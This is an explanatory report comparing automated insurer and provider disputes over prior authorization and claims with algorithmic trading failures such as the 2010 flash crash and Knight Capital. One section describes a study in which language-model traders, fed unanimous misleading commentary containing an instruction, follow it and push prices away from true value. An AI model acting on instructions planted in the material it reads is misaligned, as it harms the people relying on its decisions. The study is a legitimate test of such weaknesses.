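# Escalation when both sides of an administrative dispute are automated

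## What is an administrative dispute, and when are both sides automated?

An administrative dispute is a challenge to a decision an organization has made under written rules, and the parties settle it mostly on documents. For example, a health insurer refuses to pay for an operation, and the surgeon's office responds with the medical record and a letter arguing that the policy covers it. Similar disputes arise wherever organizations make decisions in bulk. A worker denied disability pay by an employer's benefit plan sends in doctors' reports, and the plan must decide within a set time, according to the Department of Labor's *Filing a Claim for Your Health or Disability Benefits*. A borrower who finds a stranger's debt on a credit report writes to the credit bureau, which checks the entry with the lender.

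Software suits this kind of work, and both sides of US medical disputes now use it. Insurers use it to review requests and bills. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the health policy research organization KFF, describes how hospitals and doctors use it to write those requests and bills and to contest refusals, and how patients have begun to do the same. As a result, one program's output increasingly goes to another program. This happened decades earlier in financial markets, and a large literature covers the effects. How far its lessons apply to administrative disputes depends on who acts next under the procedure, how long they may take, and who is harmed by the wait.

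### From request to final ruling

Yolanda Troublefield, an ear, nose and throat surgeon in Massachusetts, recently decided to remove the adenoids of an eight-year-old with repeated ear infections and place ear tubes. *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (Collins, 2026) reports that she asked the insurer for prior authorization, which is approval the insurer requires before a treatment if it is to pay for it. The insurer issued a denial, a refusal to approve or pay in whole or in part. The record documented the recurring infections and included a hearing test, but one part of the visit note read "acute otitis media", a current infection, because the child needed an antibiotic that day. Troublefield thinks a language model read that part and ignored the rest. Her inference fits the denial, but she cannot see the insurer's system to confirm it.

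Suppose the child has insurance through a parent's private-sector job. The Department of Labor sets out the deadlines for the plan's own decisions. The deadlines for outside review are in *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2025) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

| Stage | Who decides | Urgent request | Ordinary request before care | Claim after care |
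|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | The insurer or plan | 72 hours | 15 days | 30 days |
| Internal appeal | A different reviewer for the same plan | 72 hours | 30 days | 60 days |
| External review | An independent review organization | 72 hours | 45 days | 45 days |

An ordinary request can therefore spend 90 days awaiting decisions, not counting the time the surgeon's office spends writing. The plan can also take an extra 15 days to make the first decision for reasons beyond its control. If the plan asks for missing information, the family gets at least 45 days to supply it.

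Other kinds of insurance have different deadlines. Starting in 2026, CMS (2024) requires Medicaid plans and Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance for older people, to answer ordinary requests within seven days. The rule does not cover drugs, and its deadlines do not apply to plans that individuals buy on the federal marketplace. The previous limit was 14 days, and insurers can still extend the new one to 14, as the law firm Manatt explains in *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

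The plan must send a notice with the denial, giving its specific reason and the provision it relied on. If the reason is medical, the plan must also explain its clinical judgment or offer to do so for free. Troublefield's next step might be a "peer-to-peer" telephone call, in which the treating physician, often at the request of the hospital's billing department, makes the case to a physician who represents the insurer. Each insurer sets its own rules for these calls. Some offer them only before an appeal, some only after one, and some not at all. Where available, a call is often the quickest way to resolve the dispute, since the two physicians can often finish within seven days, according to *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, an article on getting insurers to pay for expensive bowel-disease drugs.

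Physicians still complain about these calls. Fairchild, Duncan and colleagues (2024), in *Insurance denials*, surveyed the heads of 60 academic newborn units. Of these, 41 objected that the insurer's "peer" was not a specialist in newborn care, and 46 that the calls took time from patients and other duties. Only 14 complained that the calls rarely led to payment. Some reported no problem with the calls because their hospitals wrote off the denied money to save physicians' time. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, only 16% of those who take part in such calls thought the insurer's representative often or always had the right qualifications.

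If the call fails or never happens, the family, or the surgeon acting for them, has at least 180 days to file an appeal, a formal request that the plan reconsider. The new reviewer cannot be whoever made the first decision or their subordinate, must give that decision no weight, and must consult a qualified medical professional on medical questions. Some plans require two rounds of internal appeal and must decide each in half the time allowed for a single appeal.

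After that the family has at least four months to ask for external review. An independent organization, chosen at random or by rotation, examines the file, and its ruling binds both sides. The insurer pays for the review, though a few states may charge the patient up to $25, refundable if the patient wins. Only some disputes qualify, mainly those involving medical judgment, so a dispute only about the contract's wording does not. A family that still disagrees with the plan can go to court.

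Meanwhile, the child waits or the parents pay for the surgery themselves. An insurer that has already approved a course of treatment must let the patient appeal before cutting it short, but this protection does not cover care that has not begun. Delay can harm patients. Debra Patt, a Texas breast oncologist quoted in the AMA's *Prior Authorization*, waited weeks for an insurer's physician to return her call about a new drug combination for a patient. In the meantime she gave the patient a more standard chemotherapy, which did not work. The patient eventually died of the cancer, though nobody can know whether the other drugs would have saved her.

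Now suppose the ear surgery goes ahead and the surgeon sends a claim, a request that the insurer pay for care already given. The stages are the same, but the time limits are longer, with 135 days from first decision to external ruling. Paying anything less than the full claim counts as a partial denial. The child has been treated, so only the surgeon and the hospital are still waiting, and they bear most of the cost of the dispute. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, cite an estimate that appealing costs about half of the revenue in dispute, which is a large part of why many denials go unchallenged.

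Very few cases go through every stage. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers on the federal marketplace denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, 19% of all in-network claims. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers upheld their decision in 66% of those appeals. Outside reviewers received at least 5,881 cases. Cheap automated appeals are therefore entering a system in which patients have generous appeal rights but rarely use them.

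### Drafting, recommending and acting

Software can do three quite different jobs in this procedure, and talk of "AI denials" or "AI appeals" often runs them together.

An automated system can draft text for a person to read, correct and send. Bradford Bichey, an Indiana nose specialist, built a product called Blue that listens to patient visits. When someone mentions "United", it prepares a request that fits UnitedHealthcare's published requirements, including the exclusions that the note has to rule out. Insurers also have tools for drafting letters to patients and doctors.

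Software can also recommend an answer while a person still decides. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) describe insurers' tools that check whether a patient meets the requirements and propose an answer. They also describe tools that help hospitals pick out the denials most likely to be overturned on appeal. The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial, but Mello and colleagues doubt that this requirement always achieves much. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary of the file may have a view of the right answer before starting the review. If that reviewer then accepts nearly every proposal within seconds, the software is in effect making the decision.

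Software can also act as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. For insurers, the natural use is to instantly approve requests that plainly meet the rules, and most requests do get approved. For providers, Health Harbor sells an agent that telephones insurers, gives the patient's history, and asks the insurer's staff to reprocess a denied claim because they paid similar ones before. In Replicant's *Can AI Agents Handle Prior Authorization and Claims Calls?* (2026), the agent handles only status checks and routing, and any approval, denial or dispute "still requires a person". Both vendors' accounts are sales material, but they suggest that in mid-2026 agents mostly handled the inquiries around a dispute, and only sometimes the dispute itself.

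Automated calls have caused friction even when only one side uses them and people still answer the phone on the other. On April 28, 2026, the insurer Fidelis Care (2026) told doctors and hospitals that it could not accept calls from AI systems, because its staff may discuss patient information only with a live person. Infinitus' *Payors are blocking AI agent calls* instead attributes the blocking to badly built agents, which prolong calls, tie up the lines and delay other callers. Infinitus makes calling agents itself and says that insurers do not block them, so it has an interest in blaming its competitors, but its explanation is plausible.

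In a hypothetical version of the ear surgery case, agents act for both the surgeon and the insurer. At 9:00 the surgeon's agent files the request. At 9:01 the insurer's agent refuses it, citing the acute infection. A minute later the surgeon's agent replies with the paragraph that lists the earlier infections, and the insurer's agent asks for the hearing test and receives it. Automation is better for this family because the child has an approval by 9:05 that might otherwise have taken a month and a telephone call.

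Any trouble comes from the other cases in the queue. The procedure sets a maximum time for each step but no minimum, because until now human labor did that. A hospital that writes off a denial to save an hour of a physician's time has no reason to do so once an appeal costs a few cents, even if the appeal is hopeless. The insurer can likewise ask for one more document at no cost to itself. Bruce Scott, a former AMA president, expects this kind of exchange: "Eventually, their bot is going to talk to my bot."

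Automation also spreads errors across many cases. A tired reviewer who misreads "acute" gets one file wrong, but an insurer's agent that misreads it will refuse every child whose chart uses the word, all in one morning, and so will the agents of other insurers that bought the same product. Such correlated errors, which many programs make at the same time and in the same direction, matter a great deal in the history of automated trading.

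### What an "arms race" would look like in the numbers

Mello and colleagues use "arms race" to describe how fast insurers and hospitals are buying AI. Others use it to mean that there are more disputes, that each dispute costs more to fight, or that decisions are getting harsher. These can move in opposite directions, so a single figure for all of them will be misleading.

The number of prior authorization requests is a poor measure of escalation because it grows with enrollment and includes requests that the insurer approves, which are not disputes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows requests rising every year since 2021, but enrollment grew from 22 million in 2019 to 33 million in 2024, and requests per person were 1.7 in both years. The share of denials that were appealed is a better measure. It rose from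 7.5% to 11.5%, though most of that increase happened without anything one could call an agent.

The resources spent on each dispute can be measured in hours or dollars. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* cites an AMA survey in which physicians and their staff spent 12 hours a week on about 43 requests per physician, or roughly 17 minutes each. Appeals take longer. In another survey it cites, 40% of cancer doctors in training spent over half an hour on each. Software should reduce the time for both, but total spending could still rise if offices contest more denials. For example, an office that contests 10 denials a month at $100 each spends $1,000. If a tool lowers the cost to $10 each, the office would spend $500 a month to contest 50 denials, but $2,000 to contest 200, and the insurer would have 200 appeals to answer instead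 of 10.

Harshness is the hardest of the three to measure, because the obvious statistic, the denial rate, depends on what people send in. In KFF's Medicare Advantage data, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Humana 5.8%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per enrollee and Humana 2.2, so each company issued about 13 denials per 100 enrollees. When an insurer stops requiring approval for routine care, its denial rate will go up even if it treats every remaining request exactly as before. Cheap drafting software could also raise the rate by encouraging doctors to send weaker requests.

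Denial rates also depend on when they are measured. Weinreb and Landon followed claims from 2019 through every resubmission. Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 10.5% of the money in doctors' bills and commercial insurers denied 7.8%, but after appeals the rates were nearly equal, at 4.1% and 4.2%. For hospital stays, a gap remained, with Medicare Advantage plans denying 8.3% and commercial insurers 4.1%. A proper test of harshness would compare final decisions on similar cases over time. The public Medicare Advantage figures do not allow this comparison because CMS has not collected them by type of service.

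Escalation, in the strict sense, is a rise in the volume, cost or severity of disputes caused by each side's responses to the other. Appeals may rise because patients have learned their rights, and denials may rise because an expensive new drug has come on the market. Neither increase is escalation unless the other side's reaction adds to it.

### Some terms from trading

An order in a stock market is an instruction to buy or sell a certain number of shares, usually with a limit on the price. The exchange keeps unfilled orders in a list called the order book. Suppose the book for one company has offers to sell 100 shares at $10.02 and 300 at $10.05, and the highest bid from a buyer is $10.00. Someone who wants 300 shares immediately buys 100 at $10.02 and 200 at $10.05, paying $10.04 on average, and the lowest remaining offer is now three cents higher. If 5,000 shares had been on offer at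 $10.02, the price would not have moved. The market would then have had more liquidity, which is the ease of buying or selling an asset without moving its price much. Much of this liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time (here at $10.00 and $10.02) and earn the difference. They can withdraw their offers, and when many do so together, even a modest order can move the price a long way. Many market makers now use high-frequency trading, which is automated trading that profits from reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second.

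Programs on both sides of these trades have been acting, in the full sense, for many years, and exchanges record the precise time of each order and cancellation. When something goes wrong, investigators can replay the sequence and see which program reacted to which. No other field in which programs compete has so complete a record, and the record for medical claims is far less complete. Marketplace insurers classified 36% of their reasons for denying in-network claims in 2024 as "other", and fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

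## How do trading programs turn an ordinary order or a mistake into a sudden failure?

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all the loss within the next fifteen minutes. No news came out that could explain it. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) remark that anyone who checked only the opening and closing prices would not have known that hundreds of billions of dollars had vanished and come back. Investigators still disagree about why it happened, even with the exchanges' detailed records.

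### The crash of May 6, 2010

The official account is in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, released their findings on September 30 of that year. They traced the fall to futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. These futures rise and fall in value with the index, so a fund that owns shares can sell futures to protect itself against a drop without selling the shares. One contract of the most popular version, the E-mini, was worth about $55,000 that day.

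*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff's account of the sale. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when prices were already jumpy and buyers scarce, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Later studies identify the group as Waddell & Reed. The group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute. The program had no instructions about price or how long to take.

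On an ordinary day this is a cautious way to sell. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged roughly 5,900 E-mini contracts a minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in the first thirteen minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

At first there were enough buyers. They included investors who wanted to keep the contracts, high-frequency traders, and arbitrageurs, firms that buy an asset where it is cheap and sell the same or a nearly identical asset where it costs more. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds those shares and itself trades on stock exchanges. This spread the selling from futures to shares.

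The high-frequency traders could not absorb much of the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000, and over the four days they studied, the 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. These firms profit from holding little and selling quickly. Kyle explains in his 2014 slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that they bought in the first minutes, which slowed the fall, and then sold what they had bought, which sped it up. In much of this trading, fast traders passed the same contracts among themselves, so volume rose sharply even though few contracts reached a buyer who would keep them.

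By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The halt was a circuit breaker, a preset rule that pauses or limits activity once it passes a measured threshold. The exchange had designed it to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. For the E-mini, the exchange counted as excessive any move of more than six index points, about half a percent. During the halt traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades could go through. Trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens the day. Prices steadied and soon began to climb.

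Some shares kept falling after the futures had started to rise. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors.

Some of the absurd prices were "stub quotes", placeholder offers that a market maker posts far from the real price and never expects anyone to accept. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*, report that exchanges later canceled many trades made between 2:45 and 2:50, and that more than 70% of these were sales of borrowed shares to buyers with stub quotes. They suspect that programs placed at least some of these orders, because an experienced person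 would be unlikely to borrow a share to sell it for a cent. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

### How a 9% rule can accelerate itself

In positive feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause. On May 6 the program's selling added to trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell more. How much this matters depends on what the buyers do with the contracts.

Suppose other traders exchange 1,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so it starts by selling 90. If the buyers keep them, total volume is 1,090, so the program sells 98 in the next minute, then 99, and stays there. If each contract instead changes hands five times before somebody keeps it, the 90 contracts add 450 to the volume, and the program next sells 9% of 1,450, or 131.

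| Times each contract changes hands | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 90 | 131 | 149 | 157 | 161 |
| 12 | 90 | 187 | 292 | 406 | 528 |

If each contract changes hands *m* times, every contract the program sells leads it to sell another 0.09*m* a minute later. This number is a branching ratio, the average number of further actions that one action directly causes. If the ratio is below 1, selling levels off at 90 / (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute, which is about 164 when *m* is 5. If it is above 1, which happens when each contract changes hands more than eleven times, selling keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts.

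The example is much simpler than the real market because it has no prices and all of the reselling happens within one minute. Other traders had reasons to trade more on a frightening afternoon, and E-mini volume for the whole day was more than twice the average of the previous three days. So the program would have sped up somewhat even if traders had not been reselling the same contracts to one another.

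The program did not malfunction. Its rule used trading volume as a measure of how much selling the market could take. That works when more volume means more buyers, but on May 6 volume rose while buyers disappeared.

### Why investigators disagree about the cause

The size of the sale cannot be the whole explanation. The 75,000 contracts were less than 2% of that day's E-mini trading. In preliminary findings summarized in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the regulators highlighted one firm that only sold from 2:32 to 2:51. If that was the fund group, its program sold about 40,000 contracts as prices rose in the six minutes after the pause, more than it had sold during the fall. The staff's explanation is compatible with this because it combines the sale with the shortage of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues examined all the E-mini order book data to the millisecond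 and found the staff's explanation consistent with it.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders were to blame for the crash, as many people believed. They used the three days before it to identify accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. They labeled the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price, and checked whether this relationship changed on May 6. It did for the slower market makers, but for the high-frequency traders it hardly changed while prices were falling.

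This means the fast traders did not start the crash, but they may still have made it worse. Part of their normal business is to take the last good offers just before a price moves. They usually accounted for 34% of the buying that accepted somebody else's offer, but for 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price went up. Their selling followed much the same pattern before the price went down. On a calm day this costs slower traders a little money, but on May 6 it meant that the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, just as prices dropped steeply. They therefore seem to have amplified the crash rather than caused it, although Kirilenko and colleagues avoid claiming even amplification, because holdings and prices affect each other. Their study is also not fully independent of the staff report, which relied partly on an early version of it.

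Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, emphasize the role of arbitrageurs more. US shares trade on a dozen exchanges and in private venues, and index futures trade separately. Arbitrage links these markets. When a big seller pushes the price down in one market, arbitrageurs buy there and sell elsewhere, so the seller indirectly reaches buyers in all of them. Menkveld (2017) explains that if the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in that one market.

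In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices for the same assets diverged across markets just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to fall. At the worst point, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Arbitrageurs would normally close such a gap at once. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling in these conditions cost the fund group at the center of the official account between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

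They call their evidence "suggestive", which is fair. The timing supports them, but arbitrageurs may have left partly because the market was already becoming dangerous. The theory also seems to conflict with the staff report, in which arbitrageurs spread the selling to shares. Both can be true of different minutes, since arbitrage relieved the futures market by passing some of the selling on to shares while it worked, and the pressure stayed in futures when it failed.

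In April 2015, five years after the crash, another suspect, Navinder Sarao, was arrested in London on US charges of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give other traders a false idea of supply or demand. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. Prosecutors alleged that he had filled the order book with large sell orders, priced so that nobody would accept them, and had helped cause the crash. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported. He had faced up to 380 years in prison, but a judge gave him one year of home detention because he had helped the government find other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

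Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that his orders were necessary for the crash. Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the plea, considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders were the cause. They found that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the market. On the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the order book had almost no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some firm's program was monitoring those distant orders and reacted to them. Nobody outside the firms has seen the code that was running, so this uncertainty will probably remain.

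The best supported of these explanations is that a large sale, made regardless of price, hit a market that was losing buyers, and fast traders sped up the fall. Broken arbitrage plausibly explains why there were so few buyers. The case for spoofing as a necessary cause is much weaker.

The role of the five-second pause is also uncertain. Prices recovered after it, and both the regulators' staff and Kirilenko and colleagues have treated it as a reason for the recovery. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the moment the crash started, and that the delay grew. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the late trades as delayed, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders who could not tell whether prices were current had good reason to withdraw, and the labels may have brought them back. Aldrich and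 colleagues call this idea "preliminary and tenuous" and accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

Lee and colleagues are concerned that futures, shares and funds had separate safeguards, which went off at different times. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock, automated orders probably moved to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. A pause may therefore help one market while harming another.

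### Knight Capital: a failure inside one firm

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital bought and sold 397 million shares by mistake in 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) found errors that went back seven years.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It contained an old function that Knight no longer meant to use but had never deleted. One part of the code counted how much of a customer's order had gone through and stopped the router from sending more once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this part to an earlier place in the program, which broke the old function. Feldman's brief on the SEC's case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that nobody retested the function after the move.

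This did no harm until late July 2012, when Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. A technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of them, and no colleague checked. When the market opened on August 1, orders for the new program set off the old function on that server. The function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. To fill 212 customer orders, the router sent over 4 million orders to the market, or about 19,000 for each. Knight was left with several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and the losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

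Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC listed many controls that Knight lacked, most of them simple. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those coming in, which would have shown thousands going out for every one received. It had automatic limits on its total financial exposure but had not connected them to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating. It had no adequate procedure for testing and installing code, and too little written guidance for employees on handling serious technical incidents. When Knight reviewed its safeguards, it mostly checked that the existing ones worked and gave little thought to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. It paid a $12 million penalty in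 the first case the SEC brought under a 2010 rule on such controls.

Unlike the May 2010 crash, Knight's loss did not require many programs to react to one another. Other firms accepted the trades Knight offered, and their programs could all have been working perfectly. Knight's router should have stopped when the order was complete, but that information had no effect on it. A program that files appeals could have the same kind of fault. If it failed to register an insurer's replies, it could file the same appeal thousands of times in a morning, whatever software the insurer used.

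### When many programs make the same mistake

Correlated errors can make programs fail together even if none of them reacts to another. Lee and colleagues suspected that something like this happened in the 2010 crash. They found no direct link between the crash and high-frequency trading as such, and put more blame on the number of strategies that responded to the same signals in similar ways. In their earlier simulations, markets began to break down once trend-following programs made up more than about 60% to 80% of traders. Nearly all orders were then on the same side during sharp price movements.

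Language models could make this more common, since many firms build on similar ones. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) described the problem mathematically and tested it with AI traders. They divide each trader's order into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between an asset's true value and its price. If a share is worth $120 and sells for $100, this part is an order to buy, which pushes the price towards $120. The rest of the order responds to anything else, such as a recent trend, a shortage of cash or a story in the news.

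If these leftover parts are unrelated, one trader's excess buying cancels out another's excess selling, and a larger crowd is more accurate. If they are correlated, some of the deviation never cancels. For *N* traders, the variance of the average leftover part, which measures how far the group as a whole tends to stray, is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for a single trader, and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of traders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always deviate together. The first term shrinks towards zero as traders join, but adding traders does not reduce the second term because it does not contain *N*.

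To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers. They then removed the part of the answers that the gap explained and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 could not be averaged away, so ρ was about one half. By the formula, a group of 100 such traders would have a variance of 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 for 100 unrelated traders.

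More capable models were more alike. A pair's average score on general tests of ability predicted how strongly its leftover behavior was correlated, and explained roughly half of the differences between pairs. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from a variety of companies does not address the main source of the problem. Switching to a competitor's product might therefore not protect insurers from a mistake such as misreading the word "acute".

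These results need some caution. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. Only about three pairs matched models from the same company, which is too few to show that the maker does not matter. Averaging five answers also removes much of each model's randomness, so traders that answer once would probably be less alike than these figures suggest. Most importantly, the leftover part is not always an error, because two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's opinion will also look correlated, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. The models ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment did not include the much stronger models on sale by late 2026, though the trend suggests they would be even more alike.

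Ross and colleagues also simulated a market to see how such traders affect it. The market had a single asset and ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after another third. The traders were copies of one language model, mixed in varying proportions with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. A simulated market maker was always ready to trade with them. The researchers ran the simulation with three models and gave the AI traders a roughly accurate signal of the asset's value.

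The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With no noise traders left, the average gap between the two was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders in response to a gap of a given size. Copies of one model tend to act alike, which helped here because they were all right.

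In another version, every trader also received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, AI traders still improved prices. The misleading comments all said that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30% and that traders should use a lower figure. A trader who believed this when the value rose to 120 would conclude that the asset was worth less than 100 and sell when it should have bought.

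When all the traders were AIs and the comments were misleading, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of only noise traders. Each additional AI trader widened the gap. With generic comments, all of the models' orders pushed the price in the right direction. With misleading ones, the share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the model with the highest scores on general tests.

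The misleading comments are an extreme case. They were unanimous and constant, and they contained an instruction, so the result may partly reflect models following that instruction. A real trader would usually find somebody who disagreed. Still, programs that read the same news feed or the same insurer's manual can all receive the same wrong statement at once.

The simulated market also cannot reproduce the disappearance of buyers, which mattered most in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, because its market maker quotes the same narrow spread however bad conditions get. The asset's value follows a schedule, so a fall in price cannot make traders lose confidence in it. There is only one asset, so trouble cannot spread to others. Ross and colleagues say that real markets could either strengthen or weaken the effects they found. They repeated each setting only three to five times and did not test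 whether the predicted error persists when more traders are added to the group.

Other simulations of the crash have similar limits. They can show that a mechanism could produce a crash, but records from a real market are needed to show that it did. Lee and colleagues knew of no simulator that could faithfully reproduce both the conflicting rules of different exchanges and the links between assets. Their simulated prices were statistically similar to the real ones, but very different assumptions might have produced an equally close match. Aldrich and colleagues likewise describe their model of the crash as one possible explanation among others.

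In an appendix, Ross and colleagues apply their formula to medical billing, where hospitals' programs push the general level of billing up and insurers' programs push it down. Programs within each group may also behave alike in ways unrelated to the care that patients received. If hospitals' programs learn to exploit unclear billing rules, insurers' programs that train on the resulting claims may learn to deny more of them, including sound ones, a complication absent from the simulated market. Ross and colleagues offer no billing data to test this, and say it is an open question whether the pattern they found in simulated trading occurs anywhere else.

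## Why do automated rivals keep spending when the prize does not grow?

Crashes are rare, but automated trading is costly even on calm days. Trading firms keep paying for faster equipment to win gains that stay about the same size, and other investors bear part of the expense. Economists have measured this race closely. They also have a simple model in which two sides spend money to win a fixed sum, and that model describes a dispute over a medical bill better than the trading race does.

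### The race to reach a stale offer

The S&P 500 futures at the center of the 2010 crash trade in Chicago, while SPY, a fund that holds the shares in that index, trades near New York. Suppose the futures suddenly rise. For a moment, the New York order book still contains offers to sell SPY at $200.00, although the fund is now worth $200.10. Anyone who buys at the old price gains ten cents a share. Several trading firms want to buy, and the market makers who posted the offers want to cancel them. All of them have seen the same public price from Chicago. The exchange handles messages in order of arrival, so whoever's message arrives first wins, even by a millionth of a second.

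Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared the prices of S&P 500 futures and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, from 2005 to 2011. The median duration of an arbitrage opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Opportunities were more common when prices were volatile, but they did not become rarer as traders became faster. Arbitrage between this one pair of assets was worth about $75 million a year to the winners.

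Competition usually shrinks profits because a rival can offer customers a better price. A firm racing to buy at a stale offer does not have to compete on price. It pays the old price however many rivals it has, and its gain depends on how far the futures moved.

High-frequency trading firms compete through equipment. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, list microwave links between cities, cables across oceans, trading programs built into hardware, and space on the rooftops of exchanges. If every firm becomes a microsecond faster, the same firms keep winning the same races, but a firm that stops upgrading will win hardly any. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by spending, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody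 spent.

The prize does not stay the same size in every market. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines arbitrage on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a trader buys and then quickly sells. On Binance, the gap between buying and selling was at first 70 to 80 milliseconds for most trades of one common type, and later less than 10. Profits per opportunity fell over the same period. The steady profits found in Chicago and New York therefore may not hold in other markets, and a speed race can also reduce the prize.

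### What the race costs other investors

Races are hard to measure because an exchange's public data leave out the losers, whose late orders don't change the order book. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the UK's financial regulator, which obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies on 43 days between August and October 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included the exchange's replies telling traders that their orders had arrived too late.

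Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to come too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The longest gap allowed depended on how long the exchange's computers took to process the first message, and was never more than half a millisecond.

For the average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, there were 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. The races in one company's shares took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

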